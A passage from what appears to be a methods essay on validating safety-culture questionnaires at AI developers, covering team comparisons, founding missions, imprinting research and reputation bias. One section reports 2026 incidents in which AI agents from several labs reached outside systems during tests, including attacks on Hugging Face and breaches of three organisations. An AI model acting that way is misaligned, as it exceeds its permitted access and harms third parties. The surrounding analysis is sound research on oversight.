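Predictions that two teams will score alike also matter, because a questionnaire on which every team scores differently is probably measuring something besides safety. Alignment and security teams should rate management's priorities similarly, since both see warnings that the rest of the company doesn't, and pre-training and product teams should rate their own commitment similarly. All four teams should give similar answers to an item unrelated to safety, such as how well the company's IT support works.

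A researcher who predicts that two teams' scores will be close should state the largest gap that counts as close. With 50 respondents in each team and a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus 0.3 points, so the real gap could be 0.3 even if the observed gap is zero. To have an 80% chance of confirming that two equal teams differ by less than 0.3, the researcher would need about 120 respondents in each. Many alignment teams may be too small for that, in which case the researcher should allow a larger gap or drop the prediction.

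### Other reasons why teams might differ

Even if every difference between teams goes in the predicted direction, something other than safety culture may have caused it, such as people's choices about where to work. In the 1980s the psychologist Benjamin Schneider used his attraction-selection-attrition model to explain how organisations come to be full of similar people. People apply to places that suit them, employers hire those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider was writing about whole organisations, but the same process could easily sort people among the teams of one company.

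Whether self-selection is a problem depends on what the researcher claims. If people who worry about risk join the alignment team, the team is more committed, and a valid measure of commitment should show that regardless of how the commitment arose. But self-selection is a serious problem for the claim that the team has a stronger culture, because people who each arrived worried may not share any norms about what to do when a test result looks bad.

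People who change teams can help separate the two explanations. Suppose that staff who stay in product average 3.8 on management's priorities and staff who stay in alignment average 3.1. People who move from product to alignment average 3.4 just before the move and 3.1 a year later. Of the 0.7 gap, 0.4 existed before they moved, which suggests selection, and 0.3 appeared afterwards, which suggests that the new team or its work changed their minds. Other events during the year may also have changed their answers, so the researcher should track people who stayed put over the same period. Voluntary movers are few and unusual, so reorganisations, in which the company decides who moves, are better for this purpose. A simpler check is to survey new recruits in their first week, before their colleagues have had much chance to influence them.

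Attrition can raise a team's score while nothing at the company improves. Suppose that in an alignment team of 30, 15 people rate management's priorities at 2.5 and 15 rate them at 3.7, for an average of 3.1. If ten of the critics resign, the average rises to 3.4, although nobody has changed their mind. OpenAI has seen departures of roughly this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that almost half of the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left that year, with people "individually giving up". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that the head of alignment, Jan Leike, resigned after disagreeing with the company's leaders about its core priorities. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has attributed such departures to a poor fit between himself and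 traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Schneider's model would explain them in a similar way. Researchers can allow for attrition by giving people the same questionnaire as they leave and by comparing successive surveys using only the people who answered both.

Differences in job description could also explain a gap between teams, but this explanation is the easiest to deal with. Before the survey, two or three people who know the teams should review the items and remove any whose answers could be predicted from a job advert, such as "I think about model risks every week". Comparing people who do similar work in different teams also helps. Most AI teams employ software engineers, so a gap between alignment engineers and product engineers is harder to attribute to the job than one between alignment researchers and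 product managers.

Teams being compared need to be matched on seniority and tenure. Managers tend to rate safety more favourably than front-line staff do, so a team with many senior people may score higher for that reason alone. Tenure varies a lot at fast-growing companies, and the newest staff may never have seen a launch. French-Owen reported that OpenAI had tripled its workforce to over 3,000 within a year, so at least two-thirds of its staff had been there for less than a year. Robinson, who had been there for three and a half years, counted himself among the longest-serving.

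A researcher could pair each alignment respondent with a product respondent of the same grade who joined within three months of them, and leave out anyone without a match. This reduces the sample, and small teams have few respondents to lose. It also does not remove the effect of attrition, because the long-serving members of both teams are those who chose to stay.

Knowledge of hazards is harder to handle, because it is also the reason to expect alignment staff to rate management lower. Korbak and his co-authors claim that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". If so, statistically adjusting for this knowledge may remove the gap that the theory predicts.

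An experiment would be more informative. A random half of each team would read a one-page account of a real incident at the company and how management responded before taking the survey. If product staff who read it rate management's priorities about as low as alignment staff do, a difference in knowledge probably explains the gap. If their ratings are no lower than those of product staff who didn't read it, either they already knew about the incident or the teams disagree about what it means. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking respondents whether they had heard of the incident before.

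### Deciding who counts as a member

These comparisons assume that the researcher can group people by the work they do, and an organisation chart may be a poor guide to that. Robinson worked on safety but wrote reports to accompany launches, which is neither alignment research nor product engineering. Some product engineers spend most of their time on filters that stop a model from giving dangerous answers, and some members of alignment teams maintain computing clusters.

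The gap between teams shrinks when team labels don't match the work some members do. Suppose that people who mainly do safety work average 4.2 on own commitment and everyone else averages 3.6. If 20% of the alignment team mainly does other work, and 20% of the product team mainly does safety work, the team averages become 4.08 and 3.72. The gap falls from 0.6 to 0.36, and a researcher might blame the questionnaire for a drop that the labels caused.

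It would be better to label people by what they do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose software that records how researchers divide their time among activities, including overseeing AI systems, and staff surveys that compare safety teams with pre-training teams. They want to know how far AI is taking over AI research and whether it speeds up safety work as much as other work, so neither proposal measures culture. But the time records could supply labels. Researchers validating a culture measure might count anyone who spent at least 60% of the past six months on alignment work as alignment staff, whatever their team. They could also test whether scores for own commitment rise steadily with the share of time spent on safety.

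Chan and colleagues acknowledge that time tracking raises privacy concerns. People who know that their employer logs their hours may also answer the survey less frankly. Project assignments or records of who reviewed which code are less intrusive and probably good enough.

Whatever the source of the group labels, researchers should set them before the survey opens and without asking respondents. People may consider themselves "safety people" because of the attitudes the questionnaire measures. The labels must also match the wording of the items. If an engineer reports to a product manager but works with the alignment team every day, "my team" could mean either group, so the questionnaire should name the team.

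### Registering the predictions

Advance registration means depositing a dated copy of the predictions where nobody can change it after the scores arrive. Academic researchers usually use a public registry such as the Open Science Framework. A company that wants to keep its plans private could leave a sealed copy with an outside auditor or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Hypotheses that come from one company should preferably be tested at another, since staff at OpenAI, for example, have presumably read what their former colleagues wrote about the company.

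The document should record how confident the researcher is in each prediction, because this affects whether a failure casts more doubt on the questionnaire or on the theory. Suppose a researcher is 70% confident in the questionnaire, and that the prediction always comes true if the questionnaire works and the theory is right, and half the time otherwise. If the researcher was 95% sure of the theory, a failed prediction lowers confidence in the questionnaire to about 10%. If they were only 65% sure, it lowers confidence to about 45%. Finding that alignment staff are no more committed to safety than product staff would therefore cast serious doubt on the questionnaire, but a questionnaire that finds no gap on management's priorities may still be good.

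A registration for the comparison of alignment and product staff could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Items | Exact wording, answer scale and scoring rule for each of the four kinds of item |
| Team labels | At least 60% of project time from January to June on alignment research, or on product features; leave out everyone else |
| Who assigns them | An analyst who will not see the answers and who finishes before the survey opens |
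| Main prediction | Alignment scores at least 0.3 points higher than product on own commitment and at least 0.3 lower on management's priorities |
| Reasons | Alignment staff chose the work because of risk, and they see more failures than product staff do |
| Confidence in the theory | 95% for own commitment, 65% for management's priorities |
| Pairs that should not differ | Alignment and security on management's priorities, within 0.3 points; all teams on IT support, within 0.3 points |
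| Rival causes | Match on grade and date of joining; survey new recruits and leavers; show an incident account to a random half of each team |
| Events that change a prediction | If the company dismisses safety staff before the survey closes, alignment should score below average on ease of raising concerns |
| Result that counts against the questionnaire | Alignment scores no higher than product on own commitment, or the teams differ as much on IT support as on safety |
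| Result that counts against the theory | The own-commitment gap appears, but alignment and product staff rate management's priorities alike |
| No prediction | Own team's practice in alignment and product |
| Declaration | Names, date, and a statement that nobody involved has seen any scores |

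## Sorting developers by the purpose they were founded for

Comparing whole companies requires a different theory from comparing teams. The usual theory is that people who start a company because they fear what AI could do will hire others who share that fear, and together they will form cautious habits that last as the company grows. Founders who mainly want to build AI quickly will form other habits. If so, staff at the first kind of company should still score higher on safety culture years later. This works as a known-groups test only if founders' choices last and researchers can tell which founders prioritized safety.

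### How long founders' choices last

Sociologists call the lasting effect of founding conditions imprinting. According to *Imprinting*, an entry in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations take on features typical of their social environment when they start, and historical evidence shows that organisations from the same period and region are unusually alike. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all started between 2015 and 2024, mostly in or near San Francisco, so this theory, which is about time and place, would predict similar cultures whatever their founders wanted.

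Individual founders can also have a lasting effect on a firm. *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* traces the history of Zeiss, a German optics firm whose founder insisted on high precision and scientific design. He and his partner passed these habits on through early decisions, teaching, personal example and written rules. The habits survived the Second World War, when the firm lost its technical drawings and many of its staff. The researchers chose Zeiss partly because its habits had lasted so long, so the case shows how imprinting can happen but not how often it does.

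The best evidence on how often companies change their founding model comes from James Baron and Michael Hannan's study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley, which began in 1994. Interviewers asked a founder of each company what model of organisation they had started with, and the current chief executive what the model was now. The researchers then sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the company, how it chose them and how it coordinated their work. Most of the clear answers fitted one of five models. In the "commitment" model, for instance, a company hires people who fit its culture and relies on a family-like bond to keep them.

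*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) found that founders' models helped predict which personnel policies 100 of these companies later adopted, and when. However, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) found that the models themselves often changed. The founder's model and the chief executive's fell into the same category at 94 of 156 companies (60%), but 48 of those 94 were in a leftover category for models that fitted none of the five types. Of the 86 companies that started with one of the five types, only 46 (53%) still had it, although few of the companies were more than ten years old.

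After adjustment for industry, revenue and other factors, companies that changed their founders' model failed at about three times the rate of those that did not. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains* that changes also raised staff turnover, apparently most among senior employees. Because companies that changed failed more often, a surviving company is somewhat more likely to have kept its founders' model, but the founding label is still far from a reliable guide to its current one.

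The founders were describing their plans years later and may have made them sound neater than they were. Hannan and colleagues partly address this by showing that founders' recollections predicted how much administration a company now had, while the current chief executive's model did not. If founders had adjusted their stories to fit the present, the chief executive's account should have been the better predictor. A more serious limitation is that the interviews were about how to employ people, and a founder who wants AI to be safe could run a company on any of the five models.

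A larger study, *Set in Stone* by Li, Liu and colleagues, found more stability, but it did not measure safety either. It used the language of earnings calls from 2002 to 2021 to score 6,917 companies on innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. Lasting differences between companies explained 86% of the variation in scores. A company that scored one standard deviation above average when it went public scored about 0.45 standard deviations above average in later years, other things being equal. The scores reflect values that executives mention to investors, and the starting point, going public, may come long after a company's founding.

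Founders' choices seem to last, but nobody has shown that founding a developer for safety produces a lasting safety culture. About 60% confidence in the theory seems reasonable. Under the same assumptions as for the team predictions, a failed prediction would lower confidence in the questionnaire only from 70% to 48%, and a successful one would raise it to 79%.

### What the companies said they were for

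OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit that would advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free from any need to make money. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the statement on the day it came out, including its hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words, but the copy on OpenAI's website in June 2026 ends at "as possible", without "safely". Coders who search for that word would label the company differently depending on the copy, but those who read for concern about harm probably would not, because the statement also warns of the damage that human-level AI could do if people build or use it wrongly.

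Anthropic described itself as an AI safety and research company when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Safe Superintelligence made a narrower promise in 2024, that its one goal and one product would be a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). It also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, the plainest promise of speed among the six developers here.

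Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit each have two possible founding dates. Shane Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 to "solve intelligence", and Legg said the following year that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google merged DeepMind with its Brain team in 2023 and promised faster progress and safer, more responsible systems. Facebook opened a research laboratory in 2013 to advance AI through open science, but the current unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, dates from 2025. That summer Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone and that the technology would raise new safety concerns.

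xAI's launch page in 2023 gave its goal as understanding the true nature of the universe. It did not list safety as an aim, though it named the director of the Center for AI Safety as an adviser. Elon Musk had argued a few months earlier that an AI curious about the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it.

The table applies three possible rules to these statements, using the later founding date for Google DeepMind and Meta.

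| Developer | Mentions safety or responsibility | Gives safety as the main purpose | Founders were reacting to a rival they considered dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Meta's AI unit | Yes | No | No |

The first rule puts nearly every developer in the safety group. The second splits the six companies into groups of two and four, so even perfectly separated scores would occur by chance one time in 15. The third groups OpenAI and xAI with Anthropic. A Bloomberg column in Mint supports that placement for OpenAI, whose founders presented it partly as an answer to Google's control of DeepMind. The third rule would split the six evenly only if Safe Superintelligence were grouped with Google DeepMind and Meta, which no sensible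 theory of safety culture would predict.

None of the six gave speed as its purpose, either. "Speed-founded" is an outsider's description, and a researcher who relies on founding documents can usually compare only two groups, companies founded mainly for safety and all the others.

### Anthropic in 2026

Most people would readily put Anthropic in the safety group. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded it mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and that it had a safety team before it had a product. Events in 2026 made it less clear how much we can infer about the company now from that history.

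In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. It now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead of the pledge.

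People who are very worried about AI could accept that argument, so the rewrite does not prove a weaker culture. But it could change how staff answer an item such as "Senior managers would postpone a launch to finish safety work", even if their own work had not changed.

Anthropic went public in November. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains committed to showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety. The accounts of five unnamed people cannot show what thousands of employees think, and Adler's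 remark is about the danger of the company's work more than its culture.

The research on founders gives conflicting predictions for a case like this. Using scores from employee reviews, Li and colleagues found little change in culture around public offerings. Hannan, however, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that growing companies often find looser models hard to maintain, and that some switched to tighter controls under pressure from investors. Baron and colleagues' results suggest that if Anthropic's founding model has changed, its senior staff should be the most likely to leave. Surveys from before and after the offering, with separate results for early employees, would help show which prediction is right.

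OpenAI's documents have changed too. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company eventually removed the word "safely" from the statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates the removal to the 2024 version, which says only that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The company's 2026 principles do not mention this promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The omission does not necessarily cancel the promise, and OpenAI's *Our principles* still commits the company to making safe systems and working on alignment.

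A founding label describes why a company was founded, so it stays true even if the company changes. Anthropic's label, for example, describes its founders' motives in 2021, whatever the company does now. But the link between those motives and the company's current culture may weaken. Researchers should therefore record a second label, based on the documents in force when the survey opens, and register a separate prediction for it. If scores follow the current label better than the founding one, imprinting probably doesn't explain the differences between developers.

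### Labels from incidents and staffing

Labeling companies by whether they have had a safety incident, rather than by their mission statements, would group OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google together and leave xAI and Safe Superintelligence as the apparently safe group. In 2026 the first four all disclosed or confirmed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) treats such episodes as a problem of the leading labs in general. The lack of a similar disclosure from xAI and Safe Superintelligence could mean that nothing happened, that they ran fewer such tests or that nobody checked.

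Response times are hard to compare, although they seem more informative. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. By these dates OpenAI was quicker, but its victim had already raised the alarm. A fair comparison would require records of when each company first had evidence of a breach and what it did next, which outsiders rarely have.

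Sorting developers by safety staffing instead could also be biased. The column in Mint reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, worked full time on safety. The first three companies said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic, with an estimated 119, said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. If so, a count of job titles would give a company a lower score for spreading safety work widely, even though doing so might be a sign of a good culture.

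### A procedure for assigning the labels

Founding documents are probably still the best starting point, provided the researcher treats them as data. The first step is to collect dated archive copies of each company's earliest public statement of purpose and its incorporation papers. The OpenAI example shows why a current web page is not enough. The researcher also has to decide in advance whether a merger or reorganisation counts as a new founding.

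Next come written rules. A workable set might be:

- Safety-founded: the documents give preventing harm from advanced AI as a main reason for starting the company.
- Speed-founded: they give being first or fastest as a main reason, and do not give safety as one.
- Unclear: everything else, including documents that give both reasons equal weight.

Baron and colleagues' work on start-ups is a useful precedent. Two senior researchers independently coded every transcript, using explicit default rules for answers that fitted no category neatly. Their codes matched in the large majority of cases, and when they disagreed, they usually settled on the default. Together, the defaults made up the "engineering" model, the most common of the five among founders, so ambiguous answers may have enlarged that group. For AI developers, the default should be "unclear", so that vague documents do not add companies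 to either side of the comparison.

The two coders should finish before the survey opens, so that they cannot see any scores. They will recognise the companies even with the names removed, so blinding cannot stop their existing beliefs from contaminating the labels. Requiring each coder to copy out the sentence that justifies each label makes this contamination easier for others to spot.

The researcher should then report how far the coders agreed beyond chance, usually with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Suppose one coder labels three of six companies safety-founded, two speed-founded and one unclear, and the other differs only in calling one of the speed-founded companies unclear. Observed agreement is 0.83, chance agreement is 0.36, and kappa is 0.74. If the second coder also calls one of the safety-founded companies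 unclear, kappa drops to 0.52. Because one disagreement changes kappa so much, the coders should try the rules on perhaps 30 other AI companies first, and the researcher should publish every disagreement about the six.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the comparison under every defensible labelling. In the invented six-company survey, companies A, B and C were founded for safety and average 4.1, 3.9 and 3.7. Companies D, E and F were founded for speed and average 3.8, 3.6 and 3.5. The last column gives the chance of a gap at least this large in the predicted direction if the labels were unrelated to the scores.

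| Labelling | Gap between groups | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.27 | 2 in 20 |
| C is unclear and left out | 0.37 | 1 in 10 |
| C is speed-founded | 0.35 | 1 in 15 |
| D is safety-founded | 0.33 | 1 in 15 |
| B is speed-founded | 0.20 | 3 in 15 |

The safety-founded group scores higher every time, which is mildly encouraging, but none of the results would be very surprising if only chance were at work. A researcher who chose the labels after seeing the scores could move C to the speed-founded group and report a probability of 1 in 15, while a critic could move B and report 3 in 15. Registering the list of acceptable labellings in advance, and publishing the result for each, prevents both from choosing labels to suit their case.

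## When group membership rests on reputation

The easiest way to assign group labels is by reputation, meaning what staff, experts and the public already believe about how safety-minded a company is. This takes less time than coding founding documents by fixed rules, but it can distort a known-groups test in two ways. If the reputation is wrong, some companies end up in the wrong group and the gap between the groups shrinks. Reputation can also influence how people answer the questionnaire, which widens the gap even when the questionnaire doesn't measure safety culture at all.

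### Wrong labels shrink the gap

Let a be the share of companies in the safety group that don't belong there, and b the share of companies in the speed group that don't belong there. Then, on average:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

The safety group's average is (1 − a) times the true safety average plus a times the true speed average. The speed group's average is (1 − b) times the true speed average plus b times the true safety average. The difference between the two groups' averages is therefore the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b).

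Suppose the true gap in the invented six-company survey is 0.60 standard deviations, and reputation puts one company of each kind in the wrong group. Then a and b are both one third, and the observed gap is 0.20. A researcher would probably conclude that the questionnaire barely works. If two of the three companies in each group were misplaced, the observed gap would be −0.20, and the questionnaire would seem to give weaker safety cultures higher scores.

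The formula assumes that companies placed in the wrong group are typical of the group they belong in. Suppose the three companies with strong cultures score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the three with weak cultures score 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Swapping the middle company in each group cuts the gap between the group averages from 0.60 to 0.20, as the formula predicts, but swapping the two that score 0.3 doesn't change it. Reputation is more likely to be wrong about borderline companies than about extreme ones, so the gap probably shrinks less than the formula predicts.

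A researcher could correct for wrong labels by dividing the observed gap by (1 − a − b), where a and b are the shares of the two groups that are misplaced, but nobody knows these shares for AI developers. An observed gap of 0.20 becomes 0.33 if a fifth of each group is misplaced and 0.60 if a third is. The correction also increases the margin of error by the same factor.

### Contamination can create a gap

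Wrong labels at least tend to make a questionnaire look worse than it is. Contamination by reputation usually makes it look better. A simple model is:

score = p × culture + q × reputation

Here p is how strongly the score responds to a company's actual culture, and q is how strongly it responds to the company's reputation. A valid questionnaire might have p = 0.6 and q = 0. If the two groups of companies differ by 1.0 in culture, their scores differ by 0.60. A questionnaire that measures only reputation might have p = 0 and q = 0.4. If the groups differ by 1.5 in reputation, their scores also differ by 0.60, so the researcher can't tell the two questionnaires apart from this result.

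The two faults are worse together. Suppose reputation again puts one company of each kind in the wrong group. The culture gap between the labelled groups falls from 1.0 to 0.33, so the valid questionnaire shows a gap of only 0.20. But the reputation gap is still 1.5, because reputation determined the groups, and the empty questionnaire still shows a gap of 0.60. A researcher who tried both questionnaires and kept the one with the larger gap would keep the empty one.

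Surveying 2,000 people at each company instead of 200 would measure the 0.60 more precisely without showing where it came from. In *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, a critique of popular studies of why companies succeed, Rosenzweig (2007) distinguishes noise from bias. More data can average out noise, which is random error, but not bias, which pushes every answer in the same direction.

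### How reputation gets into the answers

Staff hear how their company describes itself when they apply, during their first week and whenever an executive gives an interview, but few are present when managers decide whether to postpone a launch. An employee rating the statement "Senior managers would postpone a launch to finish safety work" may therefore rely on the company's description of itself.

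Experiments by the psychologist Barry Staw show that even people describing their own group do something similar. As Rosenzweig recounts, Staw told some groups they had done well at a task and others they had done badly, although they had all done about equally well. Members who believed their group had succeeded remembered it as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating. This is an example of the halo effect, identified by Edward Thorndike in 1920, in which people infer particular qualities from a general impression. People who have worked somewhere for years have much more evidence than Staw's groups, who were judging a single task, but they may have no more when a question concerns decisions they never saw.

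Workplaces provide some evidence of this kind, though it is harder to interpret. A 2003 study by University of Maryland researchers, mentioned in a CFO magazine article about Rosenzweig, found that financial performance predicted employee satisfaction better than satisfaction predicted performance. Good results may have given employees a rosier view of the company, or paid for better conditions.

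Reputation can also bias interviews. An interviewer who expects a company to be careful may accept a vague answer about its safety reviews, but press for details at a company with a worse reputation. Removing company names from the transcripts before coding helps reduce bias in the coding, but not in how the interviews were conducted.

Outside experts have read the same articles as everyone else, so a panel of them provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. If the press coverage is wrong about which companies are careful, five experts who rely on it could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and all be wrong. Their agreement shows that they applied the same standard, which may just be the company's reputation.

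### The halo in Fortune's ratings

Management researchers have argued for decades about this problem in *Fortune* magazine's annual list of America's most admired companies, which is based on a survey that rates large companies on qualities such as managerial talent, product quality and innovation. In *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortunes Most Admired Companies*, Brown and Perry (1994) found that a company's previous financial results heavily influenced its ratings. They concluded that researchers should remove this halo before using the ratings to study anything else, and proposed a way to do so.

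Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011), in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance*, repeated the analysis with newer ratings and found a far weaker relationship. They concluded that the list is still a useful source of reputation data. The weaker relationship is encouraging, but it shows only that the ratings now reflect more than past profits. The rest could be accurate knowledge of the companies or a halo from something else, such as a famous chief executive.

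A statistical correction for safety reputation would be harder to justify than one for profits. Such a correction typically involves predicting each company's score from its reputation and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If careful companies have earned their reputation, this would also remove much of the real difference in culture. The six-company survey would also provide only six data points for estimating the relationship between reputation and score.

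*Built to Last*, a management book by Jim Collins and Jerry Porras, shows how contamination can persist in a study designed much like a known-groups test. Collins and Porras matched 18 outstanding companies with 18 merely good ones from the same industries, and consulted more than 100 books and 3,000 documents. They concluded that the outstanding companies had, among other things, stronger cultures and core beliefs. Rosenzweig objects that much of the source material came from journalists and managers who already knew which companies had succeeded, and who would have described a successful company as having a strong culture whether or not it had one. In the five years after the study, profitability improved at only five of the outstanding companies and fell at eleven. Rosenzweig accepts that some decline was to be expected after such good years, but he thinks this much decline suggests that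 Collins and Porras had mistaken descriptions of success for its causes.

### How high reliability organisations got their name

In safety research, the group label "high reliability organisation" has uncertain foundations. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied three American organisations: the air traffic control system, the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, and the Navy's aircraft carriers. Sujan (2017) notes in *High Reliability Organisations* that the label dates from this research, which did not begin as a study of such organisations.

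The Berkeley researchers seem to have chosen the three organisations partly on impressions. The 1987 paper *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* calls them "unusually salient examples" of organisations whose performance almost matches their devotion to avoiding error. In the later *Organizing for Reliability*, the researchers recall that they "were introduced to" the organisations and thought they worked differently from the average one. APSF writes that the researchers began with organisations that "seemed to behave very reliably".

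Karlene Roberts, one of the group's leaders, proposed calling a hazardous organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that this excludes almost no organisation, because one can imagine a catastrophe at nearly every moment of a dangerous activity. Even an organisation with daily accidents could pass. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and they say that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate for high-risk work.

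Dulac and colleagues' alternative definition of safety is better, but it wouldn't identify which organisations have good cultures. They attribute the danger of carrier landings to the difficulty of the task. A crew with an excellent safety culture might still have more accidents than a careless crew with an easier job.

Sujan reports that others doubt anyone can apply the label objectively at all. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins called high reliability organisations "very elusive creatures" that exist more in theory than in reality, as quoted in the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021), a review written for the mining industry. The review also notes that all three of the original organisations were closely regulated and had little direct exposure to market pressure. A questionnaire that separated them from ordinary companies might therefore be measuring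 freedom from competition. Dulac and colleagues similarly note that aircraft carriers in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, whereas an AI developer that postpones a release may lose customers to a rival.

This dispute weakens the comparison of hospital staff with naval aviators, which gave one of the largest gaps in the older research. Naval aviation may deserve its reputation for a strong safety culture, but the aviators presumably know about that reputation, and this could have made their answers more favourable.

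An organisation's reputation can also influence which questions researchers ask. In 2001, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe published a book on high reliability with nine employee surveys for assessing how "mindful" an organisation is. Weick had previously studied carrier flight decks with Roberts. If a researcher based survey items on the habits of carrier crews and then tested them on carrier crews, the crews would score well even if those habits had nothing to do with safety. Likewise, Anthropic would score well on a questionnaire based on its own practices, whether or not those practices improve safety.

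### A commentator's verdict on Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the safety cultures of Anthropic and OpenAI in his newsletter, thezvi. He wrote that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its culture and that this shows, especially in conversations with its technical staff. He found that they had a greater sense of understanding and responsibility than staff at other developers. He wrote that OpenAI's cultural problems "clearly run deeper", citing David Robinson's resignation, the dismissal of three safety researchers, and earlier problems and incidents.

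The comparison does not define safety culture or apply the same checks to both companies, though a researcher could easily use it to label Anthropic the safety company and OpenAI the speed company. The favourable evidence about Anthropic comes from conversations with people who chose to talk to Mowshowitz, while much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from public disputes.

Mowshowitz is also more critical of Anthropic than a two-way label would suggest. He thinks even its technical staff underestimate how hard the problems are. He also says that much of the company doesn't share the technical staff's safety culture, and that some staff assume they will muddle through because they run things better than their competitors. These details would help predict differences between teams, but a single label for the company would omit them.

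Mowshowitz's standard for a good culture is also unusual. He thinks the nuclear-style precautions Robinson wants would be far better than the present culture, but not enough for superintelligence. A label based on this standard would partly reflect whether staff share his view of the danger. An engineer's beliefs about the risk of extinction might affect a company's label more than whether that engineer skips safety checks.

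The same newsletter illustrates how hard it is to keep public opinion out of the scores. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of Robinson's criticism substantial and correct. If Achiam gave OpenAI a low score in a survey, he might be relying on what he had seen at work, but a colleague who gave the same score might only have read the essay.

Still, a reputation can be well informed. Mowshowitz speaks to people at these companies, which is more than most outsiders do, and people in a small industry hear about one another's managers. The *Fortune* list provides some evidence of this. Antunovich and Laster (1998), in *Do Investors Mistake a Good Company for a Good Investment?*, examined the surveys from 1983 to 1996 and found that shares in the most admired tenth of companies earned an abnormal return (the return beyond what would be expected) of 3.2% in the year after publication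 and 8.3% over three years. The ratings therefore seem to have contained information that investors had not fully taken into account, although that information need not have concerned culture.

This defence justifies using reputation for the labels, provided that reputation does not affect the answers. Suppose informed observers place five of the six companies correctly and put one speed-founded company in the safety group. That group then has four members, a is one quarter, b is zero, and a true gap of 0.60 appears as 0.45. Most researchers could accept that reduction. However, the defence does not address q, because an accurate reputation can contaminate answers as easily as a false one.

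### Labels from records

Researchers could base the labels on records of what companies did instead of reputation, as Zohar could with his inspectors' judgments of factories. For an AI developer, such records might show completed safety tests, how long safety warnings waited for a reply, and how often managers postponed a release. Researchers would need to take the same precautions as when coding founding documents.

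Records can also mislead. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that organisations may carry out risk management as an end in itself, without reducing any risk. Its example is Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The 737 MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots had not been told about, and fatal accidents followed. A coder who only counted completed safety arguments would have counted this one in Boeing's favour.

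Records of a sacrifice by the company, such as a delayed launch or a removed feature, are a better choice. But these are also the records a company is most likely to publicise when they are flattering and withhold when they aren't. An outside auditor who could draw a random sample of launches would avoid much of this problem.

### Separating reputation from practice

A researcher could also look for companies where reputation and practice don't match. Two companies might have equally good reputations although one postpones launches for safety reasons far more often, or they might behave alike although one has a much better reputation. The table gives the model's predicted score gaps for the valid questionnaire, the empty one, and a mixed one that responds to both culture and reputation (p = 0.3 and q = 0.2).

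| Companies compared | Culture gap | Reputation gap | Valid questionnaire | Empty questionnaire | Mixed questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
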